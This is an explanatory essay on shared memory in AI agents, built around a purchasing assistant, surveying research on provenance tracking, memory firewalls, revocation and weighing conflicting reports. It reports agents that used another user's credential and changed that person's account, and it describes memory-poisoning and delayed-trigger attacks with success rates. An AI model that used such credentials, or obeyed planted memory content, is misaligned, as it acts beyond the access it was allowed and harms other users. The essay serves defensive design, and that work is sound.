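Stored information needs its own rules. If the assistant saves a note based on a misleading email, that note can affect every later task that retrieves it, as well as the task in which the assistant read the email. The buyer and the accountant share the memory, so a note from one person's session also turns up in the other's. Memory software also tends to store a summary instead of the original text, and the summary often omits the source of the information.

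*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that stored state can also authorise actions. A saved preference can fill in a tool's default inputs, and a saved credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. The paper's survey of 435 works found more research on collecting and retrieving state than on governing, repairing or deleting it.

### From a web page to company policy

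Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing assistant to compare paper suppliers, and the web reader opens a page that sets out one supplier's terms. Six weeks later, the buyer asks for a bulk order. The claim might change like this:

| Stage | Text | Apparent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's page | "Business customers pay for bulk orders in advance." | The supplier |
| Web reader's summary | "Bulk orders from this supplier are paid in advance." | The web reader |
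| Note in shared memory | "For bulk paper orders, pay in advance." | One of the users |
| Assistant's reply six weeks later | "Company policy is to pay for bulk paper orders in advance." | The company |

The supplier's terms have become the company's rule without the accountant's approval. This happened even though the page contains no hidden instruction and its sentence may accurately describe the supplier's terms. Each rewriting shortened the text in the way people want from a summary.

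Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim in its notes more confidently than the user had stated it. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

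In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in stored state so that it affects later tasks. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. In one attack that Lin and colleagues describe, ordinary queries made an agent write the malicious record itself. In another, a single interaction planted a memory that worked in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved it, but in only 35.6% of all cases, because the agent often didn't retrieve it. A company should ask which of these rates a supplier of memory software is quoting.

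*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that place content in an agent's session context, memory or reusable skills, where a later, unrelated request activates it. Agents that were rarely compromised by prompt injection within a single request were still vulnerable to these delayed attacks. Skills were the most vulnerable of the three overall.

Filtering a finished summary may come too late. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated online discussions from 200 opening posts. They ran each discussion twice, once with a hostile agent replying first and once with a constructive one. The summaries of the hostile discussions passed a standard toxicity filter, yet the agents that read them wrote more hostile replies. Cleaning the conversation before summarising it greatly reduced the effect, whereas cleaning the summary could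 leave it in place. Agents also saw the message they were answering, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. The study tested hostility rather than false authority, but in both cases summarising removes the words a filter would detect and keeps the content that influences the next agent.

### Memory provenance laundering

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study how stored information can lose its origin, as when the supplier's terms became company policy. In their experiments, an agent reads outside content during one task, and a language model condenses it into memory. The agent retrieves the memory in a later task and may take a high-risk action. In one example, a web page recommends resuming "workflow PM-A011" when setting up monitors, and the stored memory presents this as the user's own workflow.

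Their remedy is the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which is software between the agent, its memory and its tools. It stores each memory as a record with six fields:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

Here c is the text, s its source, τ its trust level, h the history of its transformations, r a set of risk labels, and e a flag for anything derived from outside content. The language model writes only c, and the platform fills in the other fields from its own logs. The firewall uses only those other fields to decide what a memory may authorise. If a supplier writes "confirmed by the accountant" in an email and the model copies the phrase into a note, the note's trust level stays the same.

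The six trust levels, from lowest to highest, permit the following:

| Trust level | Typical origin | Actions a memory at this level can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | A missing record of origin | None |
| External | Web pages, emails, messages from outsiders | Searching and reading |
| Trusted tool | An authenticated tool that used no outside data | Searching and reading |
| User history | The user's earlier requests and choices | Also opening saved workflows and account pages |
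| User confirmed | A confirmation that the user gave in the interface | Also sending, deleting, paying and changing passwords |
| System | The platform itself | All of these |

A memory often combines several sources, so Xu and colleagues apply the least-trust rule to each claim in it:

authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o) : o ∈ support(q) }

In this formula, q is one claim, such as an account number, and support(q) is the set of observations behind it. If a note combines an order number from the ledger with an account number from an email, the order number keeps the trusted-tool level and the account number gets the external level. Labelling each claim separately avoids some of the over-tainting caused by giving the whole note the lowest level of any claim in it.

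Only an endorsement recorded by the platform can raise a claim's trust level, and it applies only to the user, target, kind of action and scope it was given for. Passing a claim through a trusted tool doesn't raise its level. For example, a web reader's summary of a supplier's page still counts as external, even if the web reader is an authenticated tool.

Before each tool call, a gate compares the risk of the action with the authority of the memories that support it. The gate identifies those memories by any memory identifiers in the call or, if there are none, by looking for memories with the same account, web address or file. If several match, the gate uses the lowest authority level among them. If the match is missing or unclear, it treats every memory the agent retrieved as support for the action. A confirmed note about one supplier therefore can't raise the authority of another supplier's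 account number.

This matching is less reliable when a memory affects whether or when the agent acts. The note about paying in advance contains no account number. If the accountant had previously confirmed the supplier's account, the gate could match the payment to that confirmation without checking the note that prompted the early payment. This is another of Denning's implicit flows. The design allows confirmations with amount limits and expiry dates, which would reduce the risk, but the experiments used simple yes-or-no confirmations.

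### Results and limits of the firewall

Xu and colleagues compared the firewall with a filter that searches memories for suspicious content, and with the same gate applied to ordinary summaries that had no provenance records. These are some of the results:

| Test and memory-writing model | Defence | Successful attacks | Successful legitimate actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic cases, Qwen2.5-14B | None | 93.3% | 100% |
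| | Content filter | 20.0% | 50% |
| | Gate without provenance | 0% | 0% |
| | PPMF | 0% | 100% |
| Indirectly worded cases, Qwen2.5-14B | None | 93.3% | 100% |
| | Content filter | 93.3% | 100% |
| | PPMF | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated websites, Mistral-7B | None | 90.0% | 100% |
| | Content filter | 5.0% | 20% |
| | PPMF | 0% | 100% |

The synthetic set has 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, so 93.3% means 28 attacks succeeded. With memories from Llama 3 8B, all 30 succeeded. The models that wrote the memories are small and fairly old, but every attack also succeeded in a test with memories from the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

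A memory can be contaminated even when attacks rarely succeed. In cases built from AgentDojo, attacks using memories from Qwen2.5-3B succeeded only 8.3% of the time, but 99.0% of the malicious cases left a memory that presented outside content as the user's history, a workflow or a confirmation. A later request might still trigger those memories.

No unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall in any of the main tests, including 629 attacks that the researchers built from logs of real AgentDojo runs. The design partly guaranteed this result, because the gate refuses every high-risk action without a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks had one. The result does show that the software enforced its rule, even with memories that fooled the agent. The more informative result is that legitimate actions still worked, whereas they failed when the gate had no provenance information.

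Stating a memory's provenance in its text did not remove the need for the gate. With memories from Qwen2.5-3B, 96.7% of the synthetic attacks succeeded when the text mentioned its origins but no gate checked them, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. Asking a model to work out the origin afterwards didn't help either. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let through 98.4% of attacks.

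The zero attack success rate depends on correct metadata. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20% of the provenance records, still no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions did. When they forged confirmations in 10% of cases, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of risky actions as harmless, 11.2% did. These last two rates are close to the share of false records because the firewall has no second check to catch an attack when a record is false.

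The threat model excludes attacks that trick a user into giving a real confirmation. If a convincing email persuades the accountant to confirm a fraudster's account, the firewall will allow the payment. The tests also don't fully cover memory shared by several customers or authority passed between agents. In the purchasing system, "user confirmed" isn't precise enough, because the buyer's confirmation shouldn't release a payment. The gate would also have to check that whoever confirmed an action had the authority to approve it.

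### Signatures and lineage in MemLineage

The firewall relies on its records being intact. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses cryptography to protect them. Each user, agent or tool that may write to memory has a private key and signs its entries. An append-only log stores a fingerprint of every entry, so nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. To delete an entry, the software adds a signed marker with the reason and leaves the original fingerprint in the log.

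Signatures alone wouldn't catch the note about paying in advance, because the assistant really did write it. MemLineage therefore also records lineage, a graph that links each new entry to the entries in the model's context when it was written. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. The software then gives the new entry c a risk level:

risk(c) = max { risk(p) : w(p, c) > t }

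The level runs from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. The variable p is an older entry, w is the weight of the link and t is a threshold. This is the least-trust rule with weak influences left out. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, a gate checks the levels of the memories that influenced it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted origin can't disappear along a chain of summaries as long as the estimated influence at every link exceeds the threshold. A long chain can still lose the label if that influence fades. If the first link has an estimated influence of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, the fifth is at about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth.

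The default is also risky because an entry with no link above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker who can lower the estimated weights can remove the label. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and say that operators can choose the opposite default, though this causes more false alarms. Giving full weight to everything in the context avoids the problem but brings back over-tainting. It is probably still the better choice for notes that might affect payments.

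The main MemLineage experiment compared three defences on three kinds of attack, including one that works through a summary. Every attack succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that wrote entries under an unregistered key, while MemLineage stopped all three. The attacks and the agent's behaviour were scripted, so the results confirm the logic of the design more than its performance with a real model.

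A smaller test with real models closely resembles the purchasing example. An agent summarised a vendor's document into memory and retrieved only the summary in a second session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex with this defence could still be as high as 16%.

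MemLineage can also repair a suspicious call instead of blocking it. If an account number comes from an outsider and the software has a trusted one for the same payment, it uses the trusted one instead. In six banking tests, the agent completed five tasks with this repair and four when the gate blocked the call. The trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company would need an equally reliable source, such as the bank details on file.

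### Permission and trust in MAP-Graph

A trustworthy note can still be private. If one score covers both trust and permission, a very relevant note can outrank the restriction on reading it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, avoid this by checking permission first. Their system removes every memory that the requesting agent may not read, then ranks the others by

score = relevance × path trust

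Path trust is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects a memory's sources and the changes made to it. The system calculates it by multiplying the trust of the weakest source by several other factors, with penalties for summaries and for untrusted, private or revoked ancestors. The gate requires a path trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. It also blocks a high-risk action if any supporting memory has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

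Suppose the supplier's page has a source trust of 0.8. Summarising it reduces this by 13%, and the default allowance for the writer's reliability reduces it by another 5%, so the path trust is 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.95, or about 0.66. At that level, the note could support a request for quotes but not a payment. If the page is marked "untrusted", the system divides the result by four, giving about 0.17, which is too low to support even an answer.

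This scoring doesn't fully follow the least-trust rule. Each highly trusted ancestor adds a 5% bonus, up to 20% in total. If the assistant summarised the supplier's page together with four reliable notes, the path trust would rise from 0.66 to about 0.79. An attacker would therefore benefit from having a claim summarised alongside reliable notes. The scoring also gives a memory with no recorded source a source trust of 0.80, whereas Xu and colleagues put such memories at the lowest level.

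The researchers tested MAP-Graph and every competing method on the same 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research assistance. MAP-Graph succeeded on 94.96% of the tasks and made exactly the right decision, such as allowing an action, blocking it or hiding private details, on 72.70%. The success rate is higher because any safe refusal counts as a success when the action shouldn't go ahead. Since 1,740 of the tasks call for some kind of refusal, a system that blocked everything would succeed on 64.4%. The best competing method succeeded on 74.67%, only about ten points more.

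MAP-Graph correctly allowed 90.22% of the actions on harmless tasks. It wrongly allowed 41 actions in total, all in the 450 tasks that tested whether it required stronger evidence for riskier actions. The results come from one run per method with a small model, and the system cleared its memory between tasks, so they provide little evidence about notes that persist for months.

Removing the permission check produced the most useful result for an auditor. Success rose to 96.00% and exact decisions to 78.63% because the agents had more information, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden memory succeeded. Although the gate still stopped most harmful actions, it couldn't undo the exposure of private notes to agents. A company that measured only completed tasks and unsafe actions would miss these reads and conclude that it should remove the check.

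### Harm without an attacker

Shared memory can cause harm even when everyone is honest. Suppose the buyer asks for prices to the nearest dollar for a rough budget. The assistant saves this as the way to report prices, and next week the accountant gets invoice totals without cents. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They distinguish between contamination that affects how the agent interprets terms, how it processes data and what procedure it follows. In one of their examples, a user defines "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent later applies that definition for another user who means the calendar year.

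The researchers tested two kinds of agents running on GPT-4o. One answers questions about hospital databases by writing code and stores earlier questions and solutions in a shared memory. The other works in a Slack workspace where all users share the conversation history. In each test, one user's harmless convention entered the shared state before another user made a related request. The convention changed the second user's result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers wrote the conventions by hand and paired them with requests they might affect, so an ordinary office would see a lower rate.

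Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each interaction before storage to remove personal preferences and local definitions. If the model couldn't separate these from the useful content, it stored nothing. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets. The hospital agent's memory includes code, and a rounding rule can remain in the code after the sentence explaining it is removed. Users often received a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

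Credentials are more dangerous than preferences. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, So, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve 99 simulated users with accounts in several apps. They separated three events: another user's credential reaches the prompt, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(changed, if used)

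In a memory that mixed 763 past logins, retrieval exposed another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, but agents rarely used those credentials. DeepSeek Flash used one in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

Misuse became common in a stress test that removed the user's own credential for one app and presented someone else's as the user's. Seven models used the other person's credential in 80% to 94% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15, so the probability of harm was 43%. Across three of the models, 29 runs passed the benchmark's official check despite using another person's account, including one in which the agent bought the right earbuds with that person's saved card.

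Naming the owner prevented most of the misuse. Among 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes included owners' names, misuse fell from 92 runs to 1. Naming the owner within the sentence worked better than a tag at the end of the line, which models often ignored. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials reduced Sonnet's misuse only from 31 runs to 25. Naming the owner within the sentence also had a small drawback, since each model completed three to five fewer tasks when its memory contained only correct credentials.

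Writing an owner's name beside a credential in the notes doesn't control who can use it. When the notes listed the wrong person as owner, DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet used the credential in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, respectively. The name therefore has to come from the login session, not from the model's guess about whom it was serving. Separate storage for each user was the only arrangement that removed exposure, and So and colleagues recommend names as an addition to it. Passwords are best kept out of the notes, in a store from which the software fetches only the current user's credentials.

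### A procedure for writing to memory

Before the purchasing assistant saves anything, the software around it can take these steps:

1. **Select.** Remove instructions and personal conventions from the original text before a model summarises it. If this isn't possible, save nothing. Never save a copy of a rule that the assistant can read from the system prompt each time.
2. **Set the scope.** Record who may read the entry and for which tasks. A preference applies only to the person who expressed it, unless someone with the authority to do so extends it to others.
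3. **Label.** Record the source, the logged-in user, the time and every entry that contributed, in fields that the model can't edit. Mark whether the entry is a report, a preference, an approval or a procedure.
4. **Quarantine.** Keep new procedures and anything with an outside source from supporting consequential actions until a person endorses the specific claim. The assistant can still quote a quarantined report with its source.
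5. **Set an expiry date.** Choose it according to how quickly the information goes out of date and how much harm an old version could do.

The result for some typical entries might be:

| Entry | Who may read it | What it may support | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier's web page asks for advance payment on bulk orders | Buyer and accountant | Answers, and questions to the supplier | 30 days |
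| The buyer wants prices to the nearest dollar | Buyer | Price summaries for the buyer | End of the budget task |
| The accountant confirmed a supplier's account by phone | Accountant | Payments to that supplier into that account | One year, or when the supplier reports a change |
| A procedure for ordering through a supplier's website | Buyer | Nothing until the buyer endorses it, then orders on that site | When the website changes |

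When the assistant combines entries, the software should apply the same label rules that it applies to values combined within a task. The new entry should also get the earliest of the old entries' expiry dates. Otherwise, rewriting an old note would renew it. Lin and colleagues describe an attack that persists this way, because later memory updates refresh the injected text.

An entry should also contain the information itself instead of a link to a page that an outsider can edit later, like the page used to steer the agent Ash.

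### Revoking a bad entry and everything derived from it

Suppose the accountant discovers that the supplier's page was fake. Deleting the web reader's summary would leave the note about paying in advance, along with any procedure the assistant has based on it. Lin and colleagues note that copies also survive in places such as conversation logs, search indexes, other shared stores and the plans of tasks in progress. In a study they describe of agents that learn new skills from old ones, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, though not all of it.

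The software should therefore trace every memory derived from the bad entry and immediately stop actions from relying on those memories. It can then rebuild the useful ones from their remaining sources. MAP-Graph marks affected memories but keeps them in its records, so an auditor can still see what influenced past decisions. In its tests, it blocked all 450 actions that relied on withdrawn permission.

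Removing everything derived from a deleted source destroys much less useful memory when summaries are small and draw on few sources. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that makes all recorded descendants of a deleted source unreadable, by deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. When the model had summarised whole sessions, this made 73.0% of the derived memories unreadable, and the score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, only 3.8% of the derived memories became unreadable, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

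Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory is simpler, but it discards legitimate notes written since then. It can also bring back information that a user has asked the company to delete, or restore access that somebody has lost. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to respect current deletions and permissions.

Neither method reverses a payment. The log should link each consequential action to the memories that supported it. Then, when the accountant revokes the note, the software can list the orders and payments that relied on the note, and the company can try to recover the money.

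## Weighing reports that conflict

Provenance records can show that a note in memory came from a supplier's email, but not whether the note is true. When sources disagree, for example when an email gives a new bank account and the ledger still has the old one, the purchasing assistant has to judge which is correct. Its judgment affects what it tells the buyer and which questions it raises with the accountant. It doesn't affect who may order a payment, because a source doesn't gain the authority to give instructions by being credible.

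A report supports a claim if it is more likely to arrive when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

L = P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

To update a belief, start with the odds of the claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiply:

odds after the report = odds before the report × L

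A report with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however confident its wording, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

### Three reports of a new bank account

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a supplier has recently changed its bank account. Reports of a change come from the supplier's email, web page and agent. Each source would report a change with probability 0.8 if there had been one and 0.2 if there hadn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds of a change start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

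If the sources make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the odds become 64 to 49, a probability of about 57%. If all three copy the same message, the second and third copies would arrive whether or not that message was true, so they add no evidence. The joint ratio is then 4, and the probability is about 7.5%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that one attacker controls all three sources and would report a change in any case. Otherwise they are honest and independent. The joint ratio is

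L = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.756 / 0.504 = 1.5

| How the three sources are related | Joint ratio | Probability that the account changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 64 | 57% |
| Copies of one message | 4 | 7.5% |
| 50% chance that one attacker controls them all | 1.5 | 3% |

The assistant could receive the same three messages in all three cases. To choose between 57% and 3%, it needs to know how the sources are related, and the messages may not show this.

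A vote among conflicting sources can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the accountant phones the supplier on a known number, and the person who answers would confirm a real change 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. If the three messages are independent, it lowers the probability that the change is real from 57% to 6%, even though they outnumber it. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises the probability to 89% even if the three messages are copies.

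Reports also affect how much to trust each source. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, works through a case in which two witnesses' reports support a hypothesis and a third's counts against it. All three start out equally likely to lie, but the calculation ends with 83% confidence in each of the first two and 76% in the third. Trusting sources more because they agree is sound only if they haven't copied each other.

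### The limit an attacker sets

Let q be the probability that an attacker controls a source and would send the report whether or not it is true. Let a and b be the probabilities that an honest source would send it if the claim were true and if it were false. Then

L = [q + (1 − q)a] / [q + (1 − q)b] ≤ 1/q

The limit holds because the top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't be less than q. A source with a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control therefore can't have a ratio above 10, however accurate it is when the attacker doesn't control it.

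The company can use this limit to decide when a channel isn't good enough. Starting from 2%, reaching even odds requires a ratio of 49, so q must be no more than about 2%. Reaching 99% requires a ratio of 4,851, so q must be no more than about 1 in 4,851. Few mailboxes that strangers can write to would meet that standard. Honest mistakes about bank details are also probably much rarer than the 20% in the example, which makes q the most important number to estimate.

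The same limit applies to a group of sources that one attacker might control. With a 1% chance of shared control, three agreeing reports have a joint ratio of about 29 instead of 64. A fourth raises it to 36, but each additional one lowers it, to 12 for ten unanimous reports. The ratio falls because ten honest sources that each notice a real change 80% of the time would all report it only 11% of the time, whereas an attacker can make them unanimous every time.

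Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in archaeological and legal evidence and in cryptographic tests of whether a number is prime. They found that even a very low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence hard to reach. Some analyses of the cryptographic tests had underestimated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

### Copies and partial copies

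Many reports are only partly independent. Two subagents that summarise the same email may make different mistakes, so comparing their summaries can reveal some of those mistakes, but none of the errors in the email itself.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence several reports from the same source provide. In their simulated cases, a source has a possibly mistaken view of a yes-or-no fact and issues three reports, each of which may garble that view. Each report is right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between two reports' correctness, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies.

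| Dependence | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Joint likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

The researchers gave such cases to four commercial models and stated the reports' reliability and dependence in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, so it stayed close to the prior. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

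Many developers try to prevent double counting by instructing the model to count each source once. When the three reports from each source were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases and became less accurate, because it made them discard good evidence. The instruction made Haiku less accurate with independent reports and more accurate with copies. Developers should therefore measure whether the instruction improves accuracy, not only whether the model follows it.

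In practice, nobody gives the assistant the dependence. A useful approximation comes from estimates with normally distributed errors, where m reports with correlation ρ are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent reports. If ρ is 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies this formula to groups of AI agents. It also estimates a correlation of about 0.72 between a language-model agent's errors when it extracts information from the same document several times. Having five subagents read one email is therefore a poor substitute for a second source.

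Comparing the texts won't reliably identify copies. Three emails with the same wording could be copies or separate confirmations written from a template, and a good paraphrase makes a copy hard to recognize. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on news stories. Independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites of it did. The paper instead links rewrites through the names and quotations they share. A company can also use lineage records like MemLineage's to identify copies inside its own system.

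Asking several models to assess the same report doesn't produce independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models.

A model that checks another's work can also miss errors that both are prone to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and found that models accept an outside answer more readily if they already consider it likely. Suppose a tool returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. A model prone to the same mistake is more likely to accept 137 than another wrong answer. Models also adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them, in 93% to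 100% of cases on some logic problems. If a check matters, the software should act on the result instead of leaving that to the model.

### Scouts and split facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes two experiments in which Claude models had to decide whom to believe. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scouts. The scouts are scripted, and one lies at a fixed rate. Their reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warns the listener that a scout may be unreliable.

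As scouts lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that averages all the reports and with one that excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models recovered more of the accuracy lost by trusting every scout.

The second experiment tests whether a group can use facts that only some of its members have. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favour the worse option, but combining the facts that individual members hold reveals the better one. After a discussion, each agent votes. The better option won a majority in about 85% of 400 trials with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. When a single agent had all the facts, it chose correctly nearly every time.

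The agents could therefore reason from the facts but failed to share or act on them. After discussion, most models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Psychologists have observed since the 1980s that human groups fail in the same way, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

### Why one level of scepticism isn't enough

In the scout experiment, the listener should side with the majority against a lone liar, but in the group experiment, the members should take a lone dissenter seriously. An instruction to trust the majority more, or to trust lone voices more, would therefore help with one problem and worsen the other.

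Making the agents more sceptical of everyone doesn't correct for repeated evidence either. Suppose a group is undecided between suppliers A and B. Three members report the same fact in favour of A, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the fourth reports a fact in favour of B, with a likelihood ratio of 10. Counting the shared fact once gives odds of 10 to 4 for B, but counting it three times gives 64 to 10 for A. If the group becomes more sceptical by taking the square root of every ratio, the odds are still about 8 to 3.2 for A. Weakening all the evidence in this way never changes which side is ahead. The group has to count the shared fact only once and give the fourth member's evidence its full weight.

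It helps to distinguish a lone report that contradicts other observations of the same thing from one that adds something nobody else could have seen. The lying scout's reports eventually contradict the others, whereas the dissenter's fact can be compatible with everything the group knows. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at both tasks together. An attacker can still invent a private fact that contradicts nothing, so any private fact that would decide the outcome needs to be checked separately.

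A training experiment provides more direct evidence against applying a single level of scepticism to every report. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, trained a small Llama model to resist groups that argue for false answers. A group whose members played different persuasive roles overturned 99.5% of the model's correct answers before training and 18.2% afterwards. But the trained model also dismissed groups that were right. When the other agents supported the correct answer, it switched to a wrong one on 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%, while groups arguing for false answers still overturned only 21.5% of its correct answers.

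A discussion can also be organised to bring out facts that the group would otherwise ignore. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that tracks how certain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether recent messages contain new evidence. If the agents grow confident without new evidence, the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

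Across 65 group decisions, averaged over 12 models, agents that took turns speaking chose correctly about 26% of the time, compared with 83% under the best controller, which follows fixed rules. Removing the action that brings in quieter agents caused the largest average drop in accuracy. The turn-taking figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. The controller also tries out several messages before choosing one, so each discussion takes more computation.

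### Learning reliability from outcomes

So far, the calculations have assumed that somebody knows how reliable each source is. A system can estimate this by recording which reports turn out to be true. The simplest method keeps one score per source:

reliability = (correct reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)

A new source starts with a score of one half, and a source with 18 correct reports out of 20 scores 19/22, or 86%. But a supplier can be very reliable about delivery dates and unreliable about whether its paper suits a particular printer, so a single score will be too low for the first and too high for the second.

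Σ-Mem, which Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, describe, keeps a record for each agent that depends on the topic. A model turns each question into a direction, a list of numbers that is similar for similar questions. After someone checks the answer, the software adds the outcome to the agent's record. The agent's score on a new question is then

score = η × the sum, over past questions, of (outcome × similarity × γ^age)

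The outcome is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and age is the number of updates since that question. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so old outcomes gradually count for less, and η sets how much one new outcome can matter.

A second record tracks which agents tend to be right or wrong together. After each question, Σ-Mem compares each agent's result with the group's average and strengthens the link between agents on the same side of it. If every agent is wrong, none differs from the average, and the question adds nothing to this record. The record can therefore show that two of three agents share a weakness, but not that all three do.

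Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem with three small models that answered questions and another model that chose among their answers. They tried five models as the chooser. They simulated a change in reliability by swapping correct answers from the usually best model with wrong answers from another, while keeping the models' names the same. When they swapped 90% of the eligible answers, Σ-Mem raised the weakest chooser's accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%. When they swapped half, it lowered accuracy for four of the five choosers, because past results no longer showed which model to trust.

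In a more ordinary test on six benchmarks, Σ-Mem improved results for 27 of 30 pairings of a benchmark with the model making the choice. Using its scores as voting weights gave about 60.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for a simple majority and 57.5% for always using the best single model. Almost all the gain over the majority came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, where one of the three models was more than twice as accurate as the others. Learned weights probably help most when sources have very different strengths.

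A single score for each agent did much worse than Σ-Mem when nobody had swapped any answers, with 51.4% accuracy against 63.9% to 72.8%. It was competitive when one agent was nearly always best. However, the single score discounted older outcomes so heavily that it effectively relied on about the last ten, and a longer memory might have narrowed the gap.

### When a good record misleads

Learning from outcomes works only if someone checks them. Σ-Mem became more accurate as Feng and colleagues increased the share of questions with feedback from 5% to 100%, but a purchasing company can check far fewer reports than researchers can in a benchmark. Even if 20 checked statements from a supplier are all true, its real error rate could still be about 14%. The company also learns little about advice it didn't follow, and if a negative review makes it avoid a supplier, it may never discover that the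 review was wrong.

The most important reports are often on topics where the source has the shortest record. A supplier might have sent 200 delivery notices but never reported a change of bank account. If Σ-Mem treated the two topics as 25% similar, then before any fading, 200 accurate delivery notices would add as much to the supplier's score on bank accounts as 50 accurate reports of account changes. For payments, it would be safer to base the score only on the outcomes of earlier account changes, even if there are none.

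An attacker can build a good record by reporting accurately until a lie is worth telling. An honest supplier and a patient attacker would both produce a record of accurate small reports, so that record can't be used to tell them apart. A hacker who takes over an honest supplier's mailbox gets the supplier's good record without having to build one. A good record may show that b, the rate of honest mistakes, is low, but it provides little evidence about q, so the earlier formula's limit of 1/q still applies.

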